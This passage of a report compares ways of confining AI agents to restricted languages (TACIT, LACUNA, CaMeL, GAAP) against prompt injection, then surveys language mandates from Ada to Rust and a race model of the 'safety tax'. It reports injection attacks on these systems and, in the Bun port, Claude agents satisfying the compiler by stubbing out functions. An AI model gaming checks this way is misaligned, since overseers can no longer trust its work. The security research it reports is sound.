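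### Task success with Scala and with tool calls

The airline and retail tasks came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The scores are averages over ten runs of each task:

| Tasks solved | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
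| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

All three models did slightly better in Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The researchers attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and the typed tool descriptions, which specify exactly what each tool returns.

Between 0.3% of snippets (GPT-OSS-120B on retail tasks) and 7.9% (DeepSeek on airline tasks) needed a second attempt, and the agent usually fixed a failed snippet in one or two tries. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities. For example, agents wrote prices such as $50 in Scala strings where the dollar sign has a special meaning, so the code did not compile. Checking a snippet took less than a second. Retry rates do not show how many tokens the agents used, so the token cost ratio could be above or below 1.

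Very little Scala with capture checking exists for models to learn from, so these agents worked mainly from instructions and a description of the available operations. That was enough because the snippets were short and repetitive, and the people who set up the system had already written the difficult type declarations.

The coding test used SWE-bench Lite, 300 real problems from public software projects. MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3% of them with the usual tools of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 41.7% through TACIT. This difference of five problems is not statistically significant. By the formula used earlier for the LeetCode scores, it would have to exceed 7.9 points.

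### The claim of "no significant loss"

Odersky and colleagues conclude that agents can write capability-safe code with "no significant loss in task performance". Their results are consistent with that conclusion but don't rule out a substantial loss.

The customer-service baseline is weak because its agents use ordinary tool calls instead of writing programs. To find the cheapest flight in a given week, such an agent has to search seven dates and compare the results itself, while a Scala snippet can loop over the dates and pick the lowest price. This advantage of writing a program could hide a loss caused by the language's restrictions. To separate the two effects, the same models would have to write unrestricted Scala or Python with the same tools.

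The coding baseline was stronger, since OpenCode's usual tools include a shell and a file editor. The score fell only in this test. The researchers suggest that habits of shell use are harder to express through TACIT's operations. With 300 problems and one model, the result is compatible with no loss or with a true loss of nine points.

None of the three models in the performance tests was among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in Scala, but it might make better use of an unrestricted shell, so it could lose less or more from being restricted to Scala.

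### LACUNA: more of the work in Scala

A follow-up from the same group gives more reason for doubt. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let the agent's code direct its whole course of work. A program contains placeholders such as this one:

```scala
val overdue: List[Invoice] = agent("find the overdue invoices")
```

When the program reaches this line, a model writes Scala code to fill the placeholder. The compiler checks that the code produces a list of invoices and uses only the values and tools available at that point. The new code can contain more placeholders, so an agent can divide a task into parts as it works.

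The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If the model writes code that charges a customer and then makes a type error on the next line, the charge never happens. In Python, the charge would go through before the program failed.

The researchers ran LACUNA on 392 τ²-bench tasks, once each, with small models whose reasoning they had switched off:

| Tasks solved | Tool calls | LACUNA |
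|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

DeepSeek's loss of 14 points is large, though the paper describes its result as "on par" with tool calls. The threshold for significance here is about five points, so Gemini's loss of four points could be due to chance.

The compiler rejected 22% of the code that DeepSeek wrote for the retail tasks. For Gemini, the rate ranged from 3% on retail tasks to 89% on telephone-support tasks, where it made almost no progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the models saw little Scala in training. Switching off reasoning may also have contributed. When DeepSeek worked at high reasoning effort, the compiler rejected only 8.6% of its code, though the tasks were different (difficult research questions).

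Capture checking is optional in LACUNA, so the loss may come from Scala's ordinary type rules or from the placeholder design. Even so, TACIT's good results on customer service do not hold for every way of making an agent work in Scala.

### CaMeL: plans in restricted Python

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, pursues a similar aim in Python. One model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a Python program. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages that the plan processes. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the values in each tool call against a policy before making the call. An injection in an email can change a value in the plan but cannot add a step.

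CaMeL accepts only part of Python and does not let plans define their own functions. Models are more familiar with Python than with Scala, so the language itself should hinder them less. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this subset has features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, such as types that are known only when the program runs. It recommends a stricter language designed for security.

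Odersky and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran their systems on AgentDojo with the two models from CaMeL's evaluation:

| Tasks completed | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
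| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's. With o4-mini, however, TACIT scores lower than CaMeL in all four areas, by 28 points on workspace tasks (email, calendars and files) and by 21 on Slack tasks. With Gemini the results are mixed, and CaMeL fails almost completely on travel tasks. The table has no row for an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much any system loses.

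TACIT does worst relative to CaMeL in the two areas where it hides every message and file from the agent. CaMeL's planner sees no data in any area, so hiding the data can't fully explain this result.

Eight of 1,898 injections succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how tightly a developer restricts permissions, and that an attacker may still steer an agent into misusing a capability its task requires.

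### Planning before seeing the data

Later studies measured what CaMeL costs newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used 112 tasks about the maintenance of industrial equipment, in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists:

| Tasks completed | Unprotected | Each agent under CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
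| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The average loss is 21.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in stronger models, but it depends heavily on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had the highest unprotected score and lost slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. For example, a main agent asks a specialist for one machine's readings from a certain week. The specialist can't find them and returns readings from a nearby period. An unprotected agent could notice this and ask again, but a plan written in advance uses the wrong readings unless the agent that wrote it foresaw the problem.

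This loss would remain in any language, no matter how well the model knew it. TACIT avoids much of it because the agent sees the results of steps that involve no secrets before it writes the next snippet.

Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that may already be open. CaMeL plans on AgentDojo average 52 lines and about four branches, while plans for operating a screen average 213 lines and 40 branches. Roughly half of each screen plan consists of fallbacks that never run.

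The paper's headline result is that the restricted agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This is the share of 109 tasks, all previously solved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 without restrictions, that the restricted agent solved in at least one of five attempts. With one attempt, it solved 28%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the loss, since the unrestricted agent would probably not solve all 109 tasks again.

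### The same system in two languages

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the language. Its system, GAAP, tracks which private data an agent may share with whom and asks the user before each new kind of disclosure. The agent writes its plans in a small language the researchers designed for it. They also built a version that uses ordinary Python, and ran both with GPT-5.6 Sol.

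The agent did slightly better in the purpose-built language than in Python on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps. It did so even though GPT-5.6 Sol must have seen few or no examples of that language, so a small language for tool calls doesn't necessarily reduce an agent's success rate. However, the Python version could not track information as completely.

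GAAP did about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. Stanley and colleagues attribute failures on about 4% of all tasks to the system's structure. In one case, the plan called a second model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The second model picked one from a suspicious sender, and the plan used that email without checking it.

GAAP lets the agent see selected results and write a new plan, which CaMeL forbids. According to the developers of the AgentDyn benchmark, whom Stanley and colleagues cite, CaMeL completes none of the benchmark's tasks. A newer model doesn't necessarily help. CaMeL's success rate fell so sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol that Stanley and colleagues tested CaMeL with the older GPT-5 instead.

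In both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the scores don't reflect the time users would spend answering GAAP's questions or the tasks that would fail when they refused.

### Setting up and using TACIT

TACIT also takes work to set up. Its reusable core is about 1,000 lines of Scala, written by people who understand capture checking. Each new set of tools needs a typed description. Those for airline and retail customer service are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the descriptions that ordinary tool calls require. Agents can help write them, but a person should review them, because they determine what an agent is allowed to do.

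TACIT is open source and connects through a standard protocol for tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code and Copilot can use it without modification. Researchers have begun to build on it. LACUNA's security tests extend TACIT's, though the two teams overlap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a system similar to CaMeL with a formally verified interpreter. Its developers have tried the system only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and had to relax the defences for some kinds of task. They expect no fundamental obstacle to running the rest of AgentDojo, because TACIT already handles all four of its areas.

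This use was in research, so it is little evidence of how TACIT would perform in a company's daily work. Capture checking is also still an experimental feature of Scala, so if a company adopted TACIT now, the rules its agents work under might change.

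## Earlier language rules: the Ada mandate and memory safety

Language restrictions for AI agents are too new to show how long such rules last, but governments and companies have imposed similar ones on human programmers for decades. One of the most ambitious was the US Defense Department's requirement to use the language Ada, which lasted in various forms from 1983 to 1997.

### One language for the Pentagon

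In the early 1970s the Defense Department was paying more for computer systems even though hardware was getting cheaper. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department requested, puts the rise at 51% between 1968 and 1973. By a widely cited estimate, the department's programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects. Often only the company that had built a system could maintain it.

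The department therefore held a design competition for a common language and made the winner, Ada, a military standard in 1980. According to GAO's *Programming Language* (1989), an audit for Congress, it expected to save money by sharing software between projects, moving programs between computers and simplifying maintenance. The aim was mainly economic, but Ada is also a restricted language. For example, its compiler rejects this fragment:

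```ada
type Feet   is new Float;
type Metres is new Float;

Height : Feet   := 1200.0;
Limit  : Metres := Height;   -- rejected
```

An Ada program can define two types that both hold ordinary decimal numbers, but the compiler treats them as different kinds of value and requires an explicit conversion between them. A C compiler would accept the equivalent program without the conversion. Ada also stops a running program that reads past the end of a list.

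In June 1983 Under Secretary Richard DeLauer ordered that all new mission-critical software use Ada, starting with projects that entered advanced development from January 1984. Two directives in 1987 made the policy permanent. One covered weapon systems, and the other, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), covered all the department's software, including payroll and logistics. Outside weapons, intelligence and military command, a project could use one of nine other approved languages, which did not include C, if that would cost less over the system's life. The directive exempted commercial software that the department did not modify or maintain, and ranked it ahead of new Ada code.

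Congress then wrote the rule into law with *Public Law 101-511* (1990), which required Ada for all Defense Department software from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The Air Force told its commanders in an April 1991 memo, *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"*, to treat Ada as the norm and to analyse costs only when they wanted a waiver. The services interpreted the rules differently, and GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) found that only the Army and the Air Force required Ada for information systems.

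### The waivers that projects did not request

To use a language other than Ada, a project had to submit an analysis of its risks and lifetime costs. Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force received five waiver requests for major programs and approved all of them, while the Army approved four out of ten. The Navy received 43 requests for software on commercial computers from 1985 to 1987, and by July 1988 it had approved 23 and denied two.

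The National Research Council counted only 31 waivers of the Ada mandate across the three services between 1992 and its review. Yet in 1994, Ada made up 33% of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages. Another 22% was in C and 3% in C++, and the department had approved neither language. Some of this code was older than the rule, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

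Developers who skipped the waiver risked little. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that no Pentagon official had cracked down on them. The department also did not know which projects complied. When GAO asked for a list of projects using or planning to use Ada, it received 123 names in October 1987, and another 75 turned up over the next five months.

Some managers also used Ada where another language would have been cheaper, because they feared that a waiver request would reflect badly on them. If all projects had obeyed the rule and applied for waivers, the officials who granted them could not have judged the technical merits of every case.

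### Fewer defects, uncertain savings

The best evidence for Ada concerned defects. The National Research Council collected these comparisons with other languages:

| Type of software | Defects per 1,000 lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | Ada 0.10, C 0.68 | Ada $6.60 a line, C $10.50 |
| NASA flight dynamics | Ada 2.1, Fortran 4.8 | Ada 40% lower for the same functions |
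| Embedded weapon systems | Ada 0.30, C 0.80, C++ 0.60 | Ada $150 a line, C $175 |
| Military information systems | Ada 3.0, C 6.0, C++ 4.0 | Ada $30 a line, C and C++ $25 |

In the first comparison, a feature took 109 lines of Ada but 94 of C, so lines of code in the two languages are not equivalent. Adjusted for this difference, C cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects. Stable, highly skilled teams used both languages in one large project, which makes the comparison careful but means it may not apply elsewhere.

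The military figures are weaker evidence because they come from a proprietary database that outsiders could not examine. Much of NASA's cost saving came from reusing code, and Fortran teams made comparable gains when they adopted the same method. Ada's defect rate still stayed below half of Fortran's from 1988 to 1994. Boeing, which had chosen Ada for its airliners, found no correlation between the language of a 777 system and the number of problems in it.

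The council judged that Ada reduced defects but found the evidence too weak to show that it lowered costs. Two firms that sold Ada products had representatives on the committee.

The department could have tested whether Ada saved money in the long term, but GAO found no project designed to measure this. By 1988 the department had spent about $201 million on three organisations that promoted Ada or better software methods, and its services had committed about $190 million to studies, demonstrations and tools, though these sums may overlap. In December 1987 the Under Secretary of the Army said he had yet to see convincing evidence of long-term savings.

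### Why the mandate ended

The council recommended keeping the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, and dropping it for everything else. In April 1997 Assistant Secretary Emmett Paige went further in *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), which ended the requirement for all software. He told projects that they no longer needed waivers but should still consider Ada as one option among several.

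Poor tools explain Ada's slow start better than they explain its end. When the rule took effect in 1984, few compilers were available, and the early ones were large, slow and expensive. Some programs that had to respond within milliseconds could not meet their deadlines in Ada, so engineers wrote the critical parts in assembly language, which corresponds directly to a machine's instructions. By 1996, however, Ada's compilers were as good as those for comparable languages, and one was free.

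Ada programmers were also scarce. About 90,000 of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada, and only six of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it. Many programmers avoided Ada because they feared it would hurt their careers outside the defence industry. But the council also heard that expertise in a weapon's purpose was harder to find than knowledge of a language, and that a contractor could teach a missile engineer Ada more easily than it could teach an Ada programmer about missiles.

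Stricter enforcement would have produced more Ada, but it would also have done more harm where Ada was a poor choice. Keller, a trade journalist, quotes an executive at Rational, which sold Ada tools. The executive expected the end of the mandate to help the language because many engineers resented being forced to use it.

The growth of commercial software is a more convincing explanation for the performance loss in most of the department's applications. The loss came more from limited access to software others had written than from writing in Ada itself. In the 1970s the department's programmers wrote most software from scratch. By the 1990s they could buy databases, networking software and graphical interfaces, which usually came with connections for C. Connections for Ada often arrived months or years later and cost more. Some projects went without useful screen-design tools because the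 tools did not produce Ada code.

That does not explain why Paige also ended the rule for weapons, where there was little commercial software to buy. Money may have been one reason, since the department planned to cut its support for Ada from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997. The National Research Council had advised it to spend about $15 million a year or drop the requirement, because commercial buyers would not sustain the tools. Paige's memo gives a different reason, that projects should choose a language together with their other engineering decisions.

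Ada remained in use after the mandate ended. Route Fifty's *The return of Ada* (2008) describes renewed interest in the language. It opens with an air-traffic system of more than 1.2 million lines that Lockheed Martin delivered early and under budget, though it attributes that success to many factors.

### Restricted subsets in aircraft and trains

Boeing adopted Ada without a government mandate. In 1985 it was struggling with the variety of languages in its airliners' software, most of which its suppliers wrote. It chose Ada after consulting the suppliers, and worked with them to evaluate compilers and prepare for the change. Boeing also defined a subset of Ada for safety-critical work. On the 777, Ada made up 70% of the new code, and much of the rest was in C. Experienced teams with mature tools became modestly more productive, while others lost time to compiler problems. Boeing later said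 it had underestimated the need for retraining.

A language subset removes the features that cause the most trouble. SPARK is a subset of Ada with added specifications for a verifier to check. MISRA C, which a British motor-industry consortium first published in 1998, is a set of rules for using C in critical systems. It forbids functions that call themselves, because they can exhaust a small computer's memory, and it forbids requesting more memory while the program runs. Programmers in the aviation, rail and car industries still use both.

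Certification does not generally require either of them. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept for airborne software, prescribes no programming language. Except for less critical software, developers must set a coding standard and show that their code follows it. They must also trace requirements through the code to the tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

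A restricted language makes the evidence required for certification easier to produce. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, so a company that uses SPARK may recover part of what it spends on proofs by testing less.

Railway standards come closer to prescribing a language. EN 50128, the European standard of 2011, "highly recommends" strongly typed languages and restricted subsets for the most safety-critical software. A developer may choose something else but has to justify the decision to an assessor.

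MISRA C lets an engineer depart from a "required" rule at a particular place in the code by documenting the reason, though its few mandatory rules allow no exceptions. The Ada policy instead encouraged managers to seek one waiver for a whole system, even when only its simulator was in C. A MISRA C project can also draw on C's existing compilers, libraries and programmers, so it avoids the isolation that made Ada expensive.

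### Government advice on memory safety

The current campaign for safer languages concerns memory errors, which C and C++ permit and Rust, Java, Go and Swift largely prevent. *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Today's General Counsel) dates the US agencies' advocacy to 2022. In December 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners called on manufacturers to publish "roadmaps" for moving to memory-safe languages (CISA, 2023). In autumn 2024 CISA and the FBI set 1 January 2026 as the target date for these plans.

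These were recommendations, as Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, pointed out at the time, and CISA (2025) still called the guidance voluntary when it issued an update. A manufacturer that let the date pass therefore faced no penalty under it. In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency issued another guide. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive protection against such flaws, but the guide itself accepts that unsafe languages remain necessary in places, such as older systems, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

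Federal policy has since moved away from mandates. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal suppliers to attest to secure development practices. The office called the process unproven and burdensome. The rule did not prescribe a language, so the advice on memory safety still stands, but the government has lost one way to pressure suppliers.

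The European Union has taken the opposite course, also without naming a language. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, lets manufacturers keep writing in C, but bars them from selling digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and requires them to fix new ones at their own expense for years after the sale. Most of these duties are due to apply from December 2027. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

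### Rust in Android

Google has taken a gradual approach with its Android operating system, keeping the existing C and C++ code and encouraging its programmers to write new code in Rust. By 2025 they were adding slightly more lines of Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities that year for the first time.

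Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with around 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. Because the Rust rate is based on a single case, the true number could plausibly be as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, but that would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison also favours newer code, because researchers have had less time to find its flaws, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold.

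The one case was a buffer overflow in an image library, in code marked as unsafe, where Rust allows operations that its compiler cannot check. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the C and C++ rate, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

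Google also compared how changes in the two languages fared once programmers had submitted them:

| Rust compared with C++ | Difference |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later rolled back | About a quarter as many |

To make the comparison fair, the team looked at changes of similar size by Google's own Android programmers, many of whom write both languages. But it did not assign the work at random. If more of the C++ changes touched old, complicated parts of the system, those changes would have needed more revisions and rollbacks in any language.

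These measurements also start when a programmer submits a change, so they leave out the time spent getting Rust's compiler to accept the code, which is where a strict checker would probably slow people down. Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become more experienced in the language.

C++ is also a demanding baseline because it already requires declared types and a compilation step. Moving from C++ to Rust therefore adds fewer requirements than moving from Python would. The results don't contradict Endoh's finding that Claude Code took longer and cost more in Rust than in Python.

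### Who paid and who gained

| | Who paid | Who gained | Were breaches visible? | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada mandate | Each project | The department, years later | Rarely | Fewer defects, but poor early tools and less access to commercial software |
| Certified aircraft and trains | Manufacturers | Passengers, and manufacturers who win approval | Yes, to assessors | Slower and more expensive development |
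| Rust in Android | Google | Google and its users | Yes, in Google's own code | Faster review and fewer rollbacks than in C++ |

How long a restriction lasts depends on more than how well it works. Aircraft makers accept expensive certification because they cannot sell an uncertified airliner and their competitors bear the same cost. Ada worked well in weapons, but the Defense Department dropped the requirement to use it even there.

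The outcomes better match how costs and benefits were divided. A manager who chose Ada in 1988 had to pay for new tools and training out of the project's budget, while most of the expected savings would go to whoever maintained the system a decade later. Google pays to train its programmers in Rust, but it also saves money on security patches and failed changes. The European law would put more manufacturers in Google's position.

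A language rule can be enforced only if someone can see whether it is being followed. Google can see what language every change is in, and an aviation assessor can ask for evidence before an aircraft flies. The Pentagon had the legal power to inspect its contractors' code, but it lacked a complete list of projects, had too few experts and was reluctant to punish anyone.

Three cases cannot prove any of this, especially since the explanations were formed after the outcomes were known. The restrictions also differ in kind. The Ada mandate specified a language, certification requires evidence, and Google still let its programmers use C++. The Ada mandate lasted about 14 years, and Android has used Rust for less than half that time.

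### From programmers to AI agents

The shortage of programmers carries over least to AI agents. Once a developer has trained a model in a rare language, every copy can use it, without the career concerns that can deter human programmers. The Agnostics experiments showed that such training can need little preparation for each language. However, developers may have to repeat the work for each new model, and they have the same incentive to concentrate on popular languages as universities had in the 1990s.

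Missing tools and commercial components should also be less of an obstacle, because an agent can write the code that connects a restricted program to a C library and update it when the library changes. But a memory error in the library can still corrupt the whole program, much as external commands in TACIT are outside the Scala compiler's control. Translating the library into the restricted language would prevent this, though that is a larger job.

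Enforcement is easier for AI agents than it was under the Ada mandate in one respect. A contractor could deliver a program in C and hope that nobody objected, but an agent cannot avoid a compiler that checks its every action. However, the company that runs the agent can switch the compiler off, and its customers or a regulator may never find out. An effective rule for AI companies would therefore need inspections like those in aviation, which the Ada mandate lacked.

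One party can pay for a language restriction while another benefits, whether the programmer is a person or an AI agent. A company that uses type-checked agents to protect its own secrets is in much the same position as Google, since it pays for the restriction and also avoids the leaks. If the restriction mainly protects people outside the company, its managers face the choice that Ada's project managers did, because they would certainly have to spend money now and most of the benefit would go to others.

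## Whether competition will remove the restrictions

A company that makes its agents work in a restricted language may have to compete with companies that don't. If the language makes the agents slower or less successful, customers may leave, and the company may drop the restriction even if everyone would be safer with it. People usually make this argument about safety precautions in general, so it needs testing against the evidence about restricted languages.

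### The safety tax

A safety tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up by choosing the safer way to build or run an AI system. The phrase is a variant of "alignment tax", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed in a talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020). The EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines that term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. An aligned system tries to do what people want. "Safety tax" fits restricted languages better, because they limit what a model can deliver or do without changing its aims.

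Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it by making the safer methods work better. Training a model in Dafny would reduce the tax on verified code, while a law requiring verified code would impose it on every developer. Without such a law, a developer can avoid the whole tax by no longer verifying its code.

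### Four premises

The case for expecting developers to abandon language restrictions rests on four premises:

1. The restriction causes a performance loss that lasts.
2. The developer bears the loss, while others share most of the benefit.
3. Rivals without the restriction win customers.
4. No law, liability or agreement prevents developers from dropping it.

If all four conditions hold, a developer that keeps the restriction loses money every year and gets little in return. But any of them could be false. Better models might remove the loss, safer programs might save the developer enough to justify the restriction, customers might not notice the difference, or a law might impose the same restriction on every rival.

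The argument also depends on developers responding mainly to money. A rich or principled company could keep paying for the restrictions for years, although it would have less to spend on everything else than its rivals.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this kind of rivalry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

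The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that *n* teams have all chosen the same *s* and that none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its system is now riskier by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the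 cost are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. When *µ* is 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | A rival's success is worth half as much as one's own (*e* = 0.5) | A rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. It is 42% when both teams know both skill levels, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

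In this model, *µ* measures how much the teams differ in skill compared with the head start a team gets by skipping all precautions. If a language restriction were the only precaution, halving its performance loss would double *µ*. With five teams and *e* = 1, the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. Complete safety would require cutting the loss to one fifth of its original size. The model therefore supports reducing the performance loss as well as seeking agreements between rivals.

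Real competition between AI companies is less extreme than in the model. Several of them sell similar products at the same time, and a company that falls behind one year can catch up the next. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is disputed for some restricted languages.

### When one developer would keep the rule

The race model leaves out the second premise, since its disasters are as bad for the team that causes them as for anyone else. A simpler calculation includes it. Let *L* be the value of the work that a developer loses through the restriction, *H* the expected harm that the restriction avoids, and *b* the share of that harm that would fall on the developer. A developer that cares only about money keeps the rule if

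*L* < *b* × *H*.

Suppose the restriction costs a developer $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $15 million. If the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, it saves $2 million by spending $5 million, so it drops the restriction. It would keep the restriction if it bore more than 25% of the harm.

Making the company legally responsible for all the harm might not raise its share to 25%. The $20 million could represent a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident. If the company has only $200 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million and its share is still 10%.

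The size of *L* also depends on what competitors do. Perhaps $1 million of the $5 million pays for extra tokens and the other $4 million is profit lost when customers leave for unrestricted competitors. If a law imposed the same rule on all competitors, those customers would have no reason to leave. The cost would then fall to $1 million, and even the developer with a 10% share would keep the rule.

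Finally, the restricted program may have advantages unrelated to harm to others, such as fewer crashes or faster execution. If *G* is the value of these advantages to the developer, the condition becomes *L* < *G* + *b* × *H*. When *G* is larger than *L*, the developer has no reason to drop the restriction even if it bears none of the harm.

### Whether the loss lasts

On any fixed set of tasks, the loss has tended to shrink as models improved. With enough attempts, GPT-5.4 solved most of the Lean specifications that none of nine models had solved the year before. GPT-5.5 solved nearly as many contest problems in Rust as in Python. Training could reduce the loss further, and Odersky and colleagues suggest it as a way to close any remaining gap for Scala with capture checking.

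But the tasks customers pay for change. Once agents can prove short functions correct, companies will want proofs of whole systems, and agents still struggle to find the invariants that a system's modules share. GPT-5.5 had little trouble with Rust in contest problems, but even a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.8 often wrote Rust that failed to compile when libraries had recently changed. So the loss from working in a restricted language may disappear on older tasks but reappear on the newest ones, where companies compete hardest.

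Some losses also have little to do with how well the model uses the language. GPT-5.5 still used about 36% more tokens in Rust than in Python on a typical problem. If tokens make up a fifth of the cost of providing a product, that increase adds about 7% to the total. An agent that must commit to a plan before seeing any data will fail on some tasks in any language. People still have to decide what a specification should require.

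The first premise is therefore too simple. A lasting loss is plausible for proofs of large systems and for rigid plans. For ordinary code in Rust, the lasting loss is mostly a moderate amount of extra work, which other advantages could outweigh.

### Why Bun and GitHub moved to Rust

In 2026 several companies voluntarily moved large programs into Rust, using AI agents to do most of the work. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory themselves, as in C.

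Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice, or never freeing it. His team already tested for these errors on every change and had planned to add a strict style guide. But people have to enforce a style guide, whereas safe Rust turns most of these mistakes into compiler errors.

Agents did the port in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two others reviewed each piece of new code with instructions to find faults. When the first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the agents divided them up and worked through them. Some satisfied the compiler by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed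 the reviewers' instructions. A test suite with over a million checks made the port safe enough to accept. The tests were written in TypeScript, so the change of language didn't affect them.

GitHub made a similar change to the software that runs sessions, tools and model calls for its Copilot agents. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was impractical before agents.

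| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Previous language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A team for one or two years |
| Main reason | Memory errors | Use inside other programs, faster startup, less memory |

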